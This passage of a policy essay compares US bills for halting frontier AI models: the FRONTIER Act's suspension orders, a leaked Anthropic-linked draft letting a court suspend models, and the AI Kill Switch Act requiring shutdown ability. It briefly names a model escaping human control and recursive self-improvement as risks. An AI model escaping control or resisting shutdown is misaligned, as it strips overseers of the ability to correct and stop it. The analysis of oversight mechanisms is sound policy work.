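That would matter most if AI systems began designing their own successors with little human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). If he is right, the 110-day doubling time may soon be an overestimate, and even a two-week wait could be dangerous. He might be wrong about the date, but a legislature would have to write an emergency procedure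 before it knew whether he was.

### Bills that would change the timing

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill tracker BillTrack50 lists it as referred to committee.

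According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, its release or the company's internal use of it if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon, certain crimes the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control.

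A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would last 45 days. The secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and let it fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too immediate. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then take the case to the federal trial court in Washington.

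Such a law would solve the hardest problem for a plaintiff trying to stop a training run, because the government would no longer have to fit the danger into consumer protection law or another statute written for a different purpose. A court could also issue the order during training, before anybody had used or sold the model.

The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about twice the daily rent on 100,000 AI chips, so a rich developer near the end of an important run might pay it. The criminal penalties would be harder to ignore. According to the tracking site PolicyRisk, willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison, the attorney general could sue to enforce an order, and courts would have to handle the case quickly. A developer that disobeyed would still end up before a judge, but the judge would be enforcing an order under a statute written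 for AI.

The secretary would also have to know about the danger. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators, who would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, estimates that this requirement would cover about five companies. It points out that nothing requires the secretary to act on a referral, and that the bill provides no money and no power to demand documents. Even with the legal power to stop a model within hours, an agency could take weeks to recognize the need to act.

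Anthropic has been circulating a different bill, which Politico published on October 16. The 37-page draft would let a single federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the power as covering a model's release or use, whereas the FRONTIER Act explicitly includes development.

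Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Under the ordinary injunction test, a judge weighs both harms.

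Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting the development of advanced models, partly because it would keep state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If Congress passed that language, Florida would probably have to drop its most ambitious demand against OpenAI or base it on some other harm. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

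*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft bill's role for a court. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that somebody has to guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He added that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

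The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that an AI catastrophe might be impossible to undo, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it later. In his view, the June directive showed that the government can already do this, but in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies. He prefers a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. He also pointed out that Cimino's workplace example supports fast action, because the labor secretary can ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order (TRO) without first notifying the employer.

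Anthropic has better reasons than most companies to distrust officials, because Judge Lin has ruled that the government retaliated against it. An official with the power to stop any model could use that power, or threaten to, against a company that criticized the president. FRONTIER's written findings and expiry dates would make that harder, but a developer could lose 45 days before a court corrected a bad provisional order.

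Courts and agencies may differ less in speed than the argument suggests. Judges have ruled on emergency requests within a day, so a court could stop a model almost as fast as an agency if the statute let it act without notice and on limited evidence. The draft's burden of proof is a bigger obstacle. Commerce would have to prove an imminent disaster to a judge who owed its experts no deference, probably using evidence that mostly belonged to the developer. Congress could reduce the delay and still require a judge's approval, for example by letting Commerce stop a model for a few days and requiring a court to confirm the order before it expired.

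A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with the time between an order and compliance. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the most advanced developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Homeland Security Department could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A receiver might need minutes instead of days to stop a run if the shutdown controls worked without the old managers' passwords. Otherwise, she would have to get into the building and find an engineer, as she would today.
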